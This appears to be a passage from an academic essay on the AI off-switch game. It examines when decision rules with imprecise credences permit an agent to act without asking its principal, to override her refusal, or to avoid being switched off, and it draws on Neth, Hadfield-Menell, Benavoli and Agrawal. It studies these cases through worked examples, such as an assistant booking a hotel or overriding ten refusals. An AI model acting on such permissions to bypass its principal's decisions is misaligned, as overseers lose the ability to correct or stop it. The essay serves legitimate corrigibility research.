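Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem about the value of information. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive, and then acts only if it is. They also explain that designers of AI agents could usually ignore this kind of uncertainty, because a robot that can never learn more about U should behave as if U were certain to equal its average. The off switch changes this because the human's decision whether to press it is evidence about U. If she decided at random, approving with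 probability q whatever the action was like, the robot would have no such reason to defer. Deferring would be worth q times the average of U, which is never more than the better of acting and stopping.

The strength of the incentive, Δ, depends on what the robot believes about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution. Δ grows as the distribution gets wider and shrinks as its mean moves away from 0. If the mean is 0, Δ is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The theorem doesn't need a normal distribution, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, where the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

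### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from a 2019 book by Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for its principal, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value in that range equally likely.

1. Booking at once is worth the average, which is 10.
2. Doing nothing is worth 0.
3. If Rob defers, Alice approves with a probability of 0.6. Given that she approves, the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

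Deferring is worth 8 more than booking at once because Alice can veto the hotel. She rejects it with a probability of 0.4, in cases where booking it would have been worth −20 to her on average.

Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the value lies between −10 and 90 and so is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still defer, but gains only 0.5 by doing so. The theorem applies only when asking has no downside. If the question wasted enough of Alice's time to reduce the value by 1, the first Rob should still ask, but the second should book without asking.

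### Neth's objection

The theorem also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Neth argues that we shouldn't take this for granted, because an AI agent might not value information and so might have no incentive to find out what its principal wants.

Imprecise credences are one of Neth's reasons. Designers might well want an agent to have them, since it will probably sometimes have too little information for precise probabilities. But agents with imprecise credences may avoid free evidence, as Bradley and Steele and others have shown. Neth concludes that if we build such agents, we lose the guarantee that they will always prefer to learn about our preferences. Designers could choose not to build them, but he argues that this would be a real loss, because many people are themselves sensitive to ambiguity and might want their assistants to share that attitude.

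Neth gives two other reasons an agent may avoid evidence. Some decision theories, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent may avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. An agent may also doubt its own updating, like the assistant that might update in the wrong direction on the colleague's guess. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it.

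He is right that there is no general guarantee, but the urn case depends on evidence that leaves the agent unsure what to do. In the basic off-switch game, the robot always learns what to do from the principal's answer, so it is hard to see how information aversion could arise.

### When the answer settles the choice

The table compares the robot's options state by state.

| Option | The action is good for the principal | The action is bad for the principal |
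|---|---|---|
| Act | U, a benefit | U, a loss |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U, a benefit | 0 |

In each column, deferring does as well as the better of the other two options, so its expected utility is at least as high as theirs under every probability function. Deferring is therefore E-admissible and maximal whatever the robot's credal set contains. Γ-maximin permits it because its worst-case expected utility is at least as high as theirs, and minimax regret permits it because it has no regret under any probability function.

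These rules usually require deferring. Suppose Rob can't settle on one range for the hotel's value. Rob's credal set contains every uniform distribution that is 100 wide and starts somewhere between −60 and −10. Booking at once has an expected value between −10 and 40, so if Rob couldn't consult Alice, maximality and E-admissibility would permit it either to book or to do nothing. Deferring has an expected value between 8 and 40.5. Under every distribution, it beats booking by at least 0.5 and doing nothing by at least 8. Maximality, E-admissibility, Γ-maximin and minimax regret therefore all require Rob to defer. Interval dominance still permits booking, but only because the expected-value intervals for booking and deferring overlap.

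Before Alice answers, Rob is as undecided about the hotel as the other agent is about the bet after hearing the name of an urn. Hearing "X" makes black more probable under some functions and less probable under others, but Alice's approval raises the probability that the hotel is good for her to 1 under every function, and her rejection lowers it to 0. Rob may still have no idea how much she would enjoy the hotel, but it doesn't need to know, because it only has to choose whether to book. A permissive rule can permit an agent to pay to avoid evidence only if some answer would leave it with more than one permitted option, and each of Alice's answers leaves Rob with only one.

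Iskandar cites an earlier result by Schlee that supports the same conclusion. Even outside expected utility theory, perfect information can't have negative value as long as the agent's preferences satisfy a weak dominance condition. Alice's answer is perfect information about which of Rob's two options is better, even though it reveals only whether U is positive.

In a footnote, Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from merely asking her. If Alice's verdict takes effect automatically, he thinks Rob might refuse to defer because the verdict could be misleading. If Rob learns the verdict and then makes its own choice, it might refuse because the information has negative value to it. When the answer is clear, though, imprecise credences don't give the information negative value. Rob can predict that it will book after a "yes" and not after a "no", so asking has the same result as deferring.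 Neth's argument from imprecise credences therefore doesn't give Rob a reason to turn down a clear answer it can get without giving anything up.

His argument from faulty updating is stronger, but only as an argument against asking. In the original hotel example, Rob does better to book without asking if the probability that it will interpret Alice's answer as its opposite is above 4/13, or about 31 per cent. Such a high error rate seems unlikely with a plain "yes" or "no", since the difficulty of conditioning in large models hardly matters here. Deferring avoids the problem if Alice's verdict takes effect without Rob having to reason about it. An agent that doesn't trust its own updating therefore has a reason to leave the final choice to its principal rather than act without consulting them.

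Alice's answer must cover all of Rob's options. Suppose Rob could also book a guesthouse, but Alice can only say yes or no to the hotel, and "no" means that Rob books nothing. Deferring is then worse than booking the guesthouse in states where she would reject the hotel but be delighted with the guesthouse. If Rob keeps the choice after a "no", it may be undecided between the guesthouse and nothing, and the problem with the urns can return. If Alice instead sees the whole list and picks whatever is best for her, deferring yields the highest available utility in every state, however many options there are.

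Even a rational principal has to know enough to judge the options. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Without that assumption, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids being switched off in optimal play.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that learns what a human wants from examples of her choices. They include the case in which she has several utility functions that may conflict, so that the robot can't rank all of its options. If the human is rational, no other option dominates deferring. For an agent that follows a permissive rule, this establishes only that it may defer. Whether it may also act without asking depends on whether its credal set allows for certainty.

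### A function that is certain of endorsement

Under a function p, deferring has a higher expected utility than acting only if p gives some probability to the action being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is then as good as the robot's best alternative, and deferring to anyone else is worse.

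When an agent has imprecise credences, one of its credence functions may assign probability 1 to the principal endorsing an action while the others assign less. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the principal endorses it and −100 if not, and let p be the probability of endorsement. Acting is worth 110p − 100 and deferring is worth 10p, so deferring is better by 100(1 − p). If the credal set contains every p from 0.6 to 1, the advantage of deferring ranges from 40 at p = 0.6 to 0 at p = 1.

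That one tie is enough for both permissive rules to allow the agent to act without asking, even though asking is better under every other function in its credal set. At p = 1, no alternative is strictly better than acting.

The endpoint of the interval matters because complete ignorance about a proposition is usually represented by the interval from 0 to 1, which includes a function that assigns the proposition 1. An agent with no idea whether its principal would endorse the action may therefore act without asking, while an agent with fairly good evidence of endorsement, and an interval from 0.6 to 0.99, must defer. It seems wrong for the rule to be stricter with the agent that has better evidence.

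The exception disappears if the agent first applies a dominance filter like the one in Walley's version of maximality, which removes any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Deferring and acting are both worth 10 if the principal endorses the action, but if she doesn't, deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth −100. The filter therefore removes acting, and the agent must defer. Levi's definition of E-admissibility doesn't include this filter, so it has to be added.

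A milder filter would compare expected utilities instead of states. It would rule out an option if another was at least as good under every function in the credal set and better under at least one. This also rules out acting when p ranges from 0.6 to 1. The two filters disagree when every function in the set assigns endorsement probability 1. Acting and deferring then have equal expected utility under every function, so the milder filter lets the agent act, while the state-by-state filter still makes it defer. A designer worried about overconfident agents would probably want the state-by-state version, since it doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities.

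Both filters fail if asking has any drawback, however small. Acting at once is then better whenever the principal would have said yes, so deferring no longer dominates acting, and the agent whose interval includes 1 is again permitted to act without asking.

### When the question costs something

Most questions cause at least a short delay or interruption. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An action is again worth 10 if the principal endorses it and −100 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1 from the payoff, whatever the answer. The agent's probability of endorsement runs from 0.6 to 0.995, so the answer is not certain under any function in its credal set. The agent will do what the principal says, so asking is again equivalent to deferring.

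If p is the probability of endorsement, the options are worth:

acting at once: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

asking first: 10p − 1

stopping: 0.

Acting is at least as good as asking if the expected harm that the question would prevent is no greater than its cost:

100(1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 1 − 1/100 = 0.99.

This is the earlier test, which lets the agent skip an inquiry if some function in its credal set makes the information worth no more than it costs. Here the agent may act without asking if its upper probability of endorsement, the highest in the set, is at least 0.99. If the harm is L and asking costs c, the threshold is 1 − c/L, provided that acting is better than stopping at that probability, as it is here. The benefit of 10 doesn't affect the threshold, because the agent gets it from an endorsed action whether or not it asks first.

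| Probability of endorsement | Act at once | Ask first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (lowest) | −34 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.7975 (midpoint) | −12.275 | 6.975 | 0 |
| 0.99 (threshold) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.995 (highest) | 9.45 | 8.95 | 0 |

E-admissibility permits acting at once, because acting is the best option at 0.995. It also permits asking, which is best at 0.6. Maximality permits the same two options, and both rules exclude stopping, since asking is worth at least 5 under every function. Giving the agent a coin to toss makes no difference, because no mixture of the other options can beat acting at 0.995.

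Γ-maximin requires the agent to ask, because the worst case for asking is 5 and the worst case for acting is −34. An agent that used only the midpoint of the interval would also have to ask, because asking is better there by 19.25. Minimax regret also requires asking, which is at most 0.5 worse than the best option, while acting can be 39 worse.

The permission is uncomfortable because, compared with asking, acting gains at most 0.5 and may lose 39. Only the functions above 0.99 favour acting, and they take up about 1.3 per cent of the interval. But a credal set doesn't give its members weights, so neither permissive rule takes account of how few functions favour acting or how badly acting does under the others.

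Not all of this is due to imprecision. A precise agent with a credence of 0.995 is required to act without asking, whereas the imprecise agent may ask. But under imprecision, the agent's highest credence is enough to make acting permissible, even if the function that assigns it is an outlier.

As a result, becoming less sure may not make the agent more careful. Suppose worrying news lowers the bottom of its interval from 0.6 to 0.2 but leaves the top at 0.995. Acting would now be worth −78 in the worst case, but both permissive rules still allow it because they depend only on the top of the interval. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' plots, by contrast, a robot with precise credences has a stronger incentive to defer when it is more uncertain about U.

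Changing the costs can remove the permission in this example. If asking cost less than 0.5, or if an unendorsed action did more than 200 of harm, asking would be better than acting under every function in the set. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot with no uncertainty never defers if messages cost anything, even if the human is perfectly rational. They conclude that a human who wants to keep her off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest adding a cost for disabling the switch as a possible extension of their game. In this example, any penalty above 0.5 for acting without asking would remove the permission.

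If the agent's interval reached 1, reducing the burden of asking wouldn't help unless it fell to zero, and no amount of possible harm would remove the permission to act without asking. A penalty would still work, but it would have to be larger than the full burden of asking.

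## Asking principals whose answers are unreliable or undecided

A principal's reply can be wrong because a bad connection garbles it, she lies, or she is mistaken about what she wants. Neth argues that a small chance of a wrong reply is enough to stop an agent from deferring, even if the agent has precise credences and maximises expected utility.

His example uses the more confident version of Rob, which thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, which is a gain of 40.5 minus a loss of 0.5. Suppose that with probability ε Alice's reply is the opposite of her real preference. Deferring is then worth

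(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then does better to book without deferring. By the same calculation, whenever acting is better than stopping, deferring is worthwhile only if the error rate is below loss/(gain + loss). For the less confident Rob, this limit is about 31 per cent, the same as when Rob itself might misread a clear answer. The confident Rob can tolerate very little error because Alice's veto is worth only 0.5 to it even without errors.

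Good's theorem still holds here because it concerns free evidence, and an agent that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and acting anyway. With an error rate of 2 per cent, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after Alice says "no", because Rob was so confident beforehand that it gives substantial probability to the reply being a mistake. If Rob asks but keeps the choice, it will therefore book whatever Alice says, so asking is worth 40, the same as not asking. Deferring is worth slightly less than 40.

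Acting at once differs from deferring only in what happens after a "no". The difference in value is the probability of a "no" times the expected utility of acting after one. So an agent with precise credences prefers acting to deferring exactly when it would override a "no". If such an agent asks first, it loses nothing and the principal gains nothing, because the agent would act whatever the answer.

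An agent arguably shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes, and Neth accepts that Rob, the agent in the off-switch game, is acting rationally given its beliefs. But he objects that the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If replies can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and doubts that asking would reveal what people really want, it goes ahead without asking.

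Designers could try to make Rob assume that replies are never wrong. Neth thinks an agent this naive about people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and so would be unlikely to get important work. This objection seems hasty, because an agent could understand that people lie and still follow a rule that its own principal's reply settles the matter.

The 1.2 per cent threshold also depends on what kind of mistakes Alice makes. In Neth's example, she is as likely to reject a hotel she would love as one she would barely like. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If an action is worth u to the human, she approves it with probability

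e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a higher β means more erratic choices. They prove that if the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If we apply their pattern of mistakes to Neth's range of −10 to 90, Rob should go on deferring until Alice's overall error rate reaches about 8 per cent. Most of her errors then concern hotels that she hardly cares about either way, so they do little harm. Neth's point survives, since some threshold remains, but the threshold is less alarming.

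### When the error rate is unknown

Neth's Rob knows how often Alice's replies are wrong, but an agent may have little idea how reliable its principal is, especially if it has just started working for her. The following example uses invented numbers.

An agent assigns a probability of exactly 0.8 to its principal endorsing an action. The action is worth 10 if she endorses it and −20 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. If asked, she answers correctly with probability r, whatever she really wants. The agent's credal set contains a function for every r from 0.5, where her reply is no better than a coin toss, to 0.95.

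Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 under every function. After a "no", the expected utility of acting is

(8 − 12r) / (0.8 − 0.6r),

and asking and then doing as she says is worth 12r − 4.

| Reliability of the reply | Probability of endorsement after "yes" | Probability of endorsement after "no" | Acting after "no" | Asking and obeying | Acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
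| 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.17 | −14.8 | 7.4 | 4 |

If she says "yes", acting is worth at least 4 under every function, so the agent must act. If she says "no", acting is worth between −14.8 and 4, depending on the function, and stopping is worth 0. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice in that case, so the agent may act even after she has refused.

Asking again may not help. Suppose the principal keeps refusing and her errors are independent from one reply to the next. Under the function that treats her replies as coin tosses, the probability of endorsement stays at 0.8 however often she refuses, so both rules still let the agent act after ten refusals. Ten refusals in a row are over a hundred times more probable if she is right 95 per cent of the time than if she is answering at random, but generalised conditioning never discards a function for predicting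 badly. An updating rule that did would eventually require the agent to stop. The agent would also have to stop if the lowest reliability in the set were slightly higher. At 0.6, for example, it could override her first refusal but not her second.

The permissive rules also let the agent act without asking. For any r up to 2/3, the agent would act whatever it heard, so the reply has no value, and one such function is enough to permit acting without asking. A dominance filter helped when answers were clear, but it doesn't help here. If the principal would endorse the action but mistakenly says "no", an agent that obeys her gets 0 instead of 10. Obeying her therefore doesn't dominate acting, so the filter still permits the agent to act without asking, even though the question is free.

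An agent that follows Γ-maximin and predicts its later choices must refuse to ask. It foresees that it will act after a "yes" and stop after a "no", because the worst case for acting after a "no" is −14.8. Asking therefore amounts to obeying the principal, which has a worst case of 2, while acting at once is worth 4. The agent would accept any loss below 2 to avoid hearing her answer. Under Bradley and Steele's treatment of later choices, maximality permits the agent to accept a loss up to the same amount.

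This is the problem with imprecise credences that Neth had in mind. It arises here because an answer of unknown reliability, unlike a clear one, can leave the agent with two permitted choices.

If the agent could choose a whole plan, Γ-maximin would permit asking, but only if the agent then ignored the reply and acted anyway. Minimax regret serves the principal better. Among plans without randomising, it requires the agent to ask and obey, which is never more than 2 worse than the best plan, while acting at once can be 3.4 worse.

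The agent loses all these permissions if it is sure that the principal is right more than two thirds of the time. With a range from 0.7 to 0.95, acting after a "no" is worth less than −1 under every function, and asking and obeying is worth at least 4.4. Both permissive rules then require the agent to ask and to respect a refusal. Whether the agent may ignore her therefore depends on its lowest estimate of her reliability.

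Making an unendorsed action more harmful changes which replies the agent may ignore. If such an action were worth −200 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth −32. The agent could not override a refusal, because acting after a "no" would be worth −32 or less. But it could still stop after a "yes", or stop without asking, though it could also act after a "yes". Most people would worry much more about an agent that overrides a refusal than about one that is too slow to accept permission.

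In all of these calculations, a "no" matters only as evidence about what the principal wants, but people often mean more than that by it. A customer who tells a builder not to knock down a wall has decided what will happen to the wall, and the builder shouldn't treat her words as an imperfect measurement of her utility function. An agent that follows a permissive rule will respect such a decision only if respect for decisions is built into its utilities or its options.

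### Principals who see only part of the situation

A principal can answer honestly and reason perfectly but still lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies this with an example about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

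| Operating system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 to her on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-style code at once and asks only about new-style code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but now she refuses only code that would have crashed her computer. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, which is the best possible.

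If the assistant waits only when it has written new-style code, she can infer which kind of code it wrote from whether it waits. She couldn't infer this if it always waited.

An assistant should sometimes defer less to a human who is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, it should run one kind of code without asking and wait only with the other, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra information lets her make a finer distinction when the assistant asks, which makes it worthwhile to ask about only one kind of code.

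Letting the assistant send its principal more messages can also make it defer less, if it still can't tell her everything it has observed. If it can tell her everything, or if its observations add nothing to what she already knows, there is a best policy on which it always defers. So an assistant tidying a folder that its principal knows thoroughly loses nothing by leaving the choice to her, while one that has found something unexpected in the drafts should tell her about it when it asks.

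These policies maximise the human's expected payoff, but Garber, Subramani and their co-authors give two reasons to worry about them. A payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, and designers should in any case know when an assistant has an incentive to avoid shutdown. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their agents have precise probabilities and follow the best joint policy, so the examples don't depend on permissive rules. But if a credal set includes the probabilities from the file example, E-admissibility permits an assistant choosing between joint policies to run the old-style code without asking.

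### Several agents answering to one principal

Whether an agent should ask may also depend on what other agents do. Agrawal and colleagues study a game in which each agent can act, wait for human approval or switch off. In AI safety, an agent that accepts human correction is usually called corrigible. In this game, an agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. For a group to be corrigible, all the agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing its choice alone. Waiting must also be at least as good for each agent as its alternatives in every Nash equilibrium.

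If the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is provably corrigible exactly when each member is, and the argument extends to more agents. This result has been called "knife-edge". In several cases where the combined value isn't that sum, agents that would each have asked when working alone stop asking when they work together.

Their threshold for normal beliefs shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two agents thinks its own action is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the human's β is 10. An agent should defer if the average is at most 20² / (2 × 10) = 20, so each agent would defer if it were alone. Now suppose that doing both actions adds a benefit of 20. If one agent is going to act, the other's action adds 30 on average, which is above the threshold, so the other agent should act without asking. This holds for both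 agents, so there is an equilibrium in which neither asks.

The agents in this model have precise beliefs and know each other's beliefs. An agent with imprecise credences might have no idea whether the other will ask. If one function in its credal set assigns probability 1 to the other agent acting and another assigns probability 1 to the other agent staying off, acting is best under the first and waiting is best under the second. Both permissive rules then allow the agent to do either.

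### Learning from a principal's choices

In the off-switch game, a principal gives a verdict on one proposal. In practice an agent often has to work out what she wants from choices she made earlier. Benavoli and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another player, who then acts on it. Their running example is an assistant that helps someone in customer service decide whether to refund a buyer straight away or ask for the product back. The game has these steps:

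1. Chance determines the human's utility function and the mistakes she will make.
2. She sends the robot a message, which is a list of her choices between pairs of options.
3. The robot uses the list to update a probability distribution over her possible utility functions.
4. The robot compares a new option with the status quo. It can adopt the new option, keep the status quo or defer to her.
5. If the robot defers, she chooses between the two, and may make a mistake.

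The principal's mistakes come from random noise. She picks the new option if its utility plus a noise term is higher than the status quo's utility plus a separate noise term. She is therefore nearly always right when one option is much better, but her choice is close to random when they are almost equally good.

The main result is that the robot will never defer to someone who makes such mistakes if it is certain of her utility function. Suppose it is certain that the new option is worth 6 to her and the status quo 4, and the noise in her judgement of each has a standard deviation of 1. She would pick the new option about 92 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth about 5.84, while adopting the new option without asking is worth 6. Whatever the numbers, deferring gives a weighted average of the two options' values, which is lower than the value of the option the robot already believes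 is better.

If the robot is uncertain enough, her choice becomes informative despite the noise. Suppose the robot's best estimates are still 6 and 4, but its uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 2. Deferring is worth about 6.05, slightly more than adopting the new option. If the standard deviation is 1, deferring is worth about 5.87, and the robot shouldn't defer. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deferring to a fallible human, which agrees with what Neth found for the hotel.

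Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and how accurately they calculated that uncertainty made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to Neth's worry that exact updating is computationally intractable. The answer is reasonable for their simulated problems, but it can't restore a guarantee that the agent will always defer.

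They answer his worry about deception more briefly, arguing that a human has no reason to mislead a robot that only wants to maximise her utility, so she does best by being honest. This argument covers deliberate lies in a game with one human and one robot, but not a principal who deceives herself. They also accept that people may have reasons to lie when several humans and several AI systems are involved.

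Neth argues for giving agents sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that how a robot learns is separate from what it learns about. A robot can use one precise prior to learn that a person has incomplete preferences. This is true, but it doesn't remove the need to choose the prior. Benavoli and colleagues said in their earlier paper that their shared, known prior is unlikely to exist in real applications. An agent that can't justify any single prior still has imprecise credences about its principal, whether or not her preferences are complete.

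### Principals with no verdict to give

So far, the principal has had a preference that the agent might fail to learn, but sometimes she has none. Suppose the principal with the folder of old drafts wants both a tidy folder and a full record of her work. Deleting the drafts would tidy the folder but leave the record incomplete, and she has no fixed view on how to weigh the two. Her indecision does not come from a lack of information about the drafts.

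Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as having two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂. If neither option is better on both, she can't rank them. If someone makes her choose anyway, in their model she picks a weight w, which varies a little from one occasion to the next, and chooses the option with the higher value of wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂.

Suppose deleting a folder is better by 4 for tidiness and worse by 3 for her records. Her weight on tidiness averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses to delete whenever that weight is above 3/7, about 76 per cent of the time, so if the robot shows her the same folder on several days, she will sometimes say "delete" and sometimes "keep". If deleting were also better for her records, she would say "delete" every time.

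A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she mildly prefers deleting and chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when her weights vary only slightly, her forced choices have approximately the same form as those of someone with one utility function and random noise. The apparent noise is greatest where her two purposes conflict most. She has made no mistake, but a robot with a single confident estimate of her utility function will refuse to defer to her, because it never defers to someone who seems to make mistakes.

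This matters for training language models because human raters usually have to pick one of two answers, with no way to say that they can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the procedure is "flawed from the start". The lemma shows only that forced choices can hide incomparability. How much harm this does depends on how often raters face real conflicts and on whether the system treats its estimates as certain.

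One proposed remedy is to let people answer that neither option is better. A robot can then learn more than one utility function from their choices. In one simulation, a simulated person made 100 choices and could select more than one option each time. From these choices, the method recovered two hidden utility functions, up to changes that would leave every choice the same.

This result is weaker than the one for a person with a single utility function, which they say it essentially restores. Deferring is always optimal when a rational human has a single utility function and the robot is uncertain, but it is only undominated when she has two. In their model, a person who can't rank a new option above the status quo keeps the status quo. Suppose the robot knows for certain that she can't rank deleting the drafts against keeping them. If it defers, she keeps them. If it acts, it can delete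 them, which is better for tidiness and worse for her records. A permissive rule applied to her two utility functions allows both deferring and deleting.

This permission arises because the principal has no verdict, whereas the permissions that depend on the agent's credences arise because the agent doesn't know her verdict. A reliable answer would remove the agent's freedom to choose in those cases. Here her honest answer is "I can't decide", which leaves the agent as free as it was before, and neither asking more often nor communicating more reliably would change that.

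A person may also have a preference too slight for her to notice. In this case, which Benavoli and colleagues treat separately, she has one utility function but can't tell two options apart when their utilities are close. She may also answer "I can't decide", but she will lose little whichever she chooses. The principal who is torn over her drafts loses substantially on one of the two things she cares about, whichever draft she chooses. An agent that hears "I can't decide" should therefore find out which of these two situations the person is in.

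If the agent insists on an answer and she says "delete", it can reasonably delete the drafts, since the folder is hers and she has now made a decision. But it should not treat that answer as evidence of a settled preference and delete the drafts in her next folder without asking.

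## When a permission not to ask becomes dangerous

An assistant that checked every step with its principal would be little use to her, and she would probably start approving its requests without reading them. But freedom to act without asking becomes dangerous when something important depends on the agent's asking and its decision rule leaves it just as free not to ask. There are at least five arguments that permissive rules put agents in that position. All five have decent replies, but some of the replies work only for people who already know a good deal about the agent.

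### A permission is not a guarantee

The simplest argument is about what we can rely on:

1. Whenever a permissive rule allows both asking and acting at once, an agent can follow it perfectly and not ask.
2. In some of these cases, a single failure to ask would be disastrous.
3. So knowing that an agent follows a permissive rule isn't enough to rely on it in those cases.

Neth describes a more general version of this problem as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI agents will defer to people. Any such proof has to assume something about how the agents choose and what they can learn. Strong assumptions, like those of the off-switch game, guarantee deference, but only for agents that maximise expected utility, are certain to update by conditioning and have perfect access to human preferences. Many agents may not meet these conditions. Weaker assumptions cover more agents but imply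 little about whether they will defer.

Neth doesn't distinguish agents that must refuse to defer from agents that merely may. The difference matters for permissive rules such as maximality. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits learning, for every credal set, so nobody has to find the right prior before applying their theorem. But the theorem doesn't ensure that the agent ever asks.

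Neth allows that some assumptions might be weak enough to cover nearly all plausible agents and still strong enough to prove something useful, but he thinks it unclear whether we can find them. The case of a principal who always answers clearly and correctly comes close. Deferring to her does at least as well as acting or stopping in every state, so the argument for deferring doesn't require expected utility or any particular prior. But it still assumes perfect access to what she wants, which is probably the least realistic of the three assumptions.

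Even a small chance of failing to ask on each occasion can make at least one failure likely over many occasions. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing to ask on each of 500 independent occasions. The probability that it asks every time is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 99.3 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 50,000 on each occasion.

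A lot depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the agent has a 99 per cent chance of always asking and a 1 per cent chance of never asking. The chance of at least one failure is then only 1 per cent, but any failure means 500 of them. The expected number of failures is five either way. Independent failures are worse if a single one does all the damage, while a shared habit is worse if people could tolerate a few failures but not hundreds. Copies of one AI system probably share many of their habits, so a shared habit may be the better model of them, though a habit of never asking would at least show up in the first test.

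The 1 per cent is an assumption, of course, and doesn't follow from any permissive rule.

A defender of permissive rules can reply that no decision rule guarantees good conduct by itself, that people rely on many things without proof, and that permission not to ask does no harm if the agent dependably asks anyway. Neth considers a similar reply, that failures to defer may be possible but extremely rare. He answers that even one failure could be catastrophic, and that we have no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

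Neth is right about who has to supply the evidence, but he doesn't estimate how often agents would fail to defer. His argument about faulty updating, for example, establishes only that any chance of a mistake creates some decision in which the agent should refuse information, and the agent might never face that decision. So this first argument shows only that anyone who relies on an agent with a permissive rule needs to know how it picks among its permitted options, and that they can't learn this from the rule. It doesn't show that permissive rules are dangerous in themselves.

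### Two good bets, both declined

The next argument is that a rational agent won't make a series of choices if it can foresee that another series open to it would leave it better off, whatever happens. Permissive rules sometimes permit such a series. On this argument, they therefore permit irrational conduct, even though each choice looks fine when considered alone.

Elga's example uses two bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. The agent cares only about money, knows that it will be offered A and then B, and knows that its opinion of H won't change in between. Its credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

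| Probability of H | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Decline both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If the agent decides on each bet as it comes, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to decline A, because A loses money on average when the probability of H is 0.8. They also permit it to decline B, which loses money on average when that probability is 0.1. But an agent that declines both gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed it 5.

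This is a missed gain rather than a loss, but it can easily be turned into a loss. Suppose the agent already holds both bets and can pay 1 to hand back either one. Handing back A is worthwhile if the probability of H is above 0.64, and handing back B is worthwhile if it is below 0.36. Both are permitted, and an agent that does one and then the other pays 2 to give up a guaranteed 5.

Elga thinks declining both bets is obviously irrational, and admits that he has no further argument for this. Not everyone agrees. Teddy Seidenfeld once relayed a remark, attributed to General George C. Marshall, that a coward is someone who won't take either side of a bet at odds of one to two, and added that he was sure cowards may be rational.

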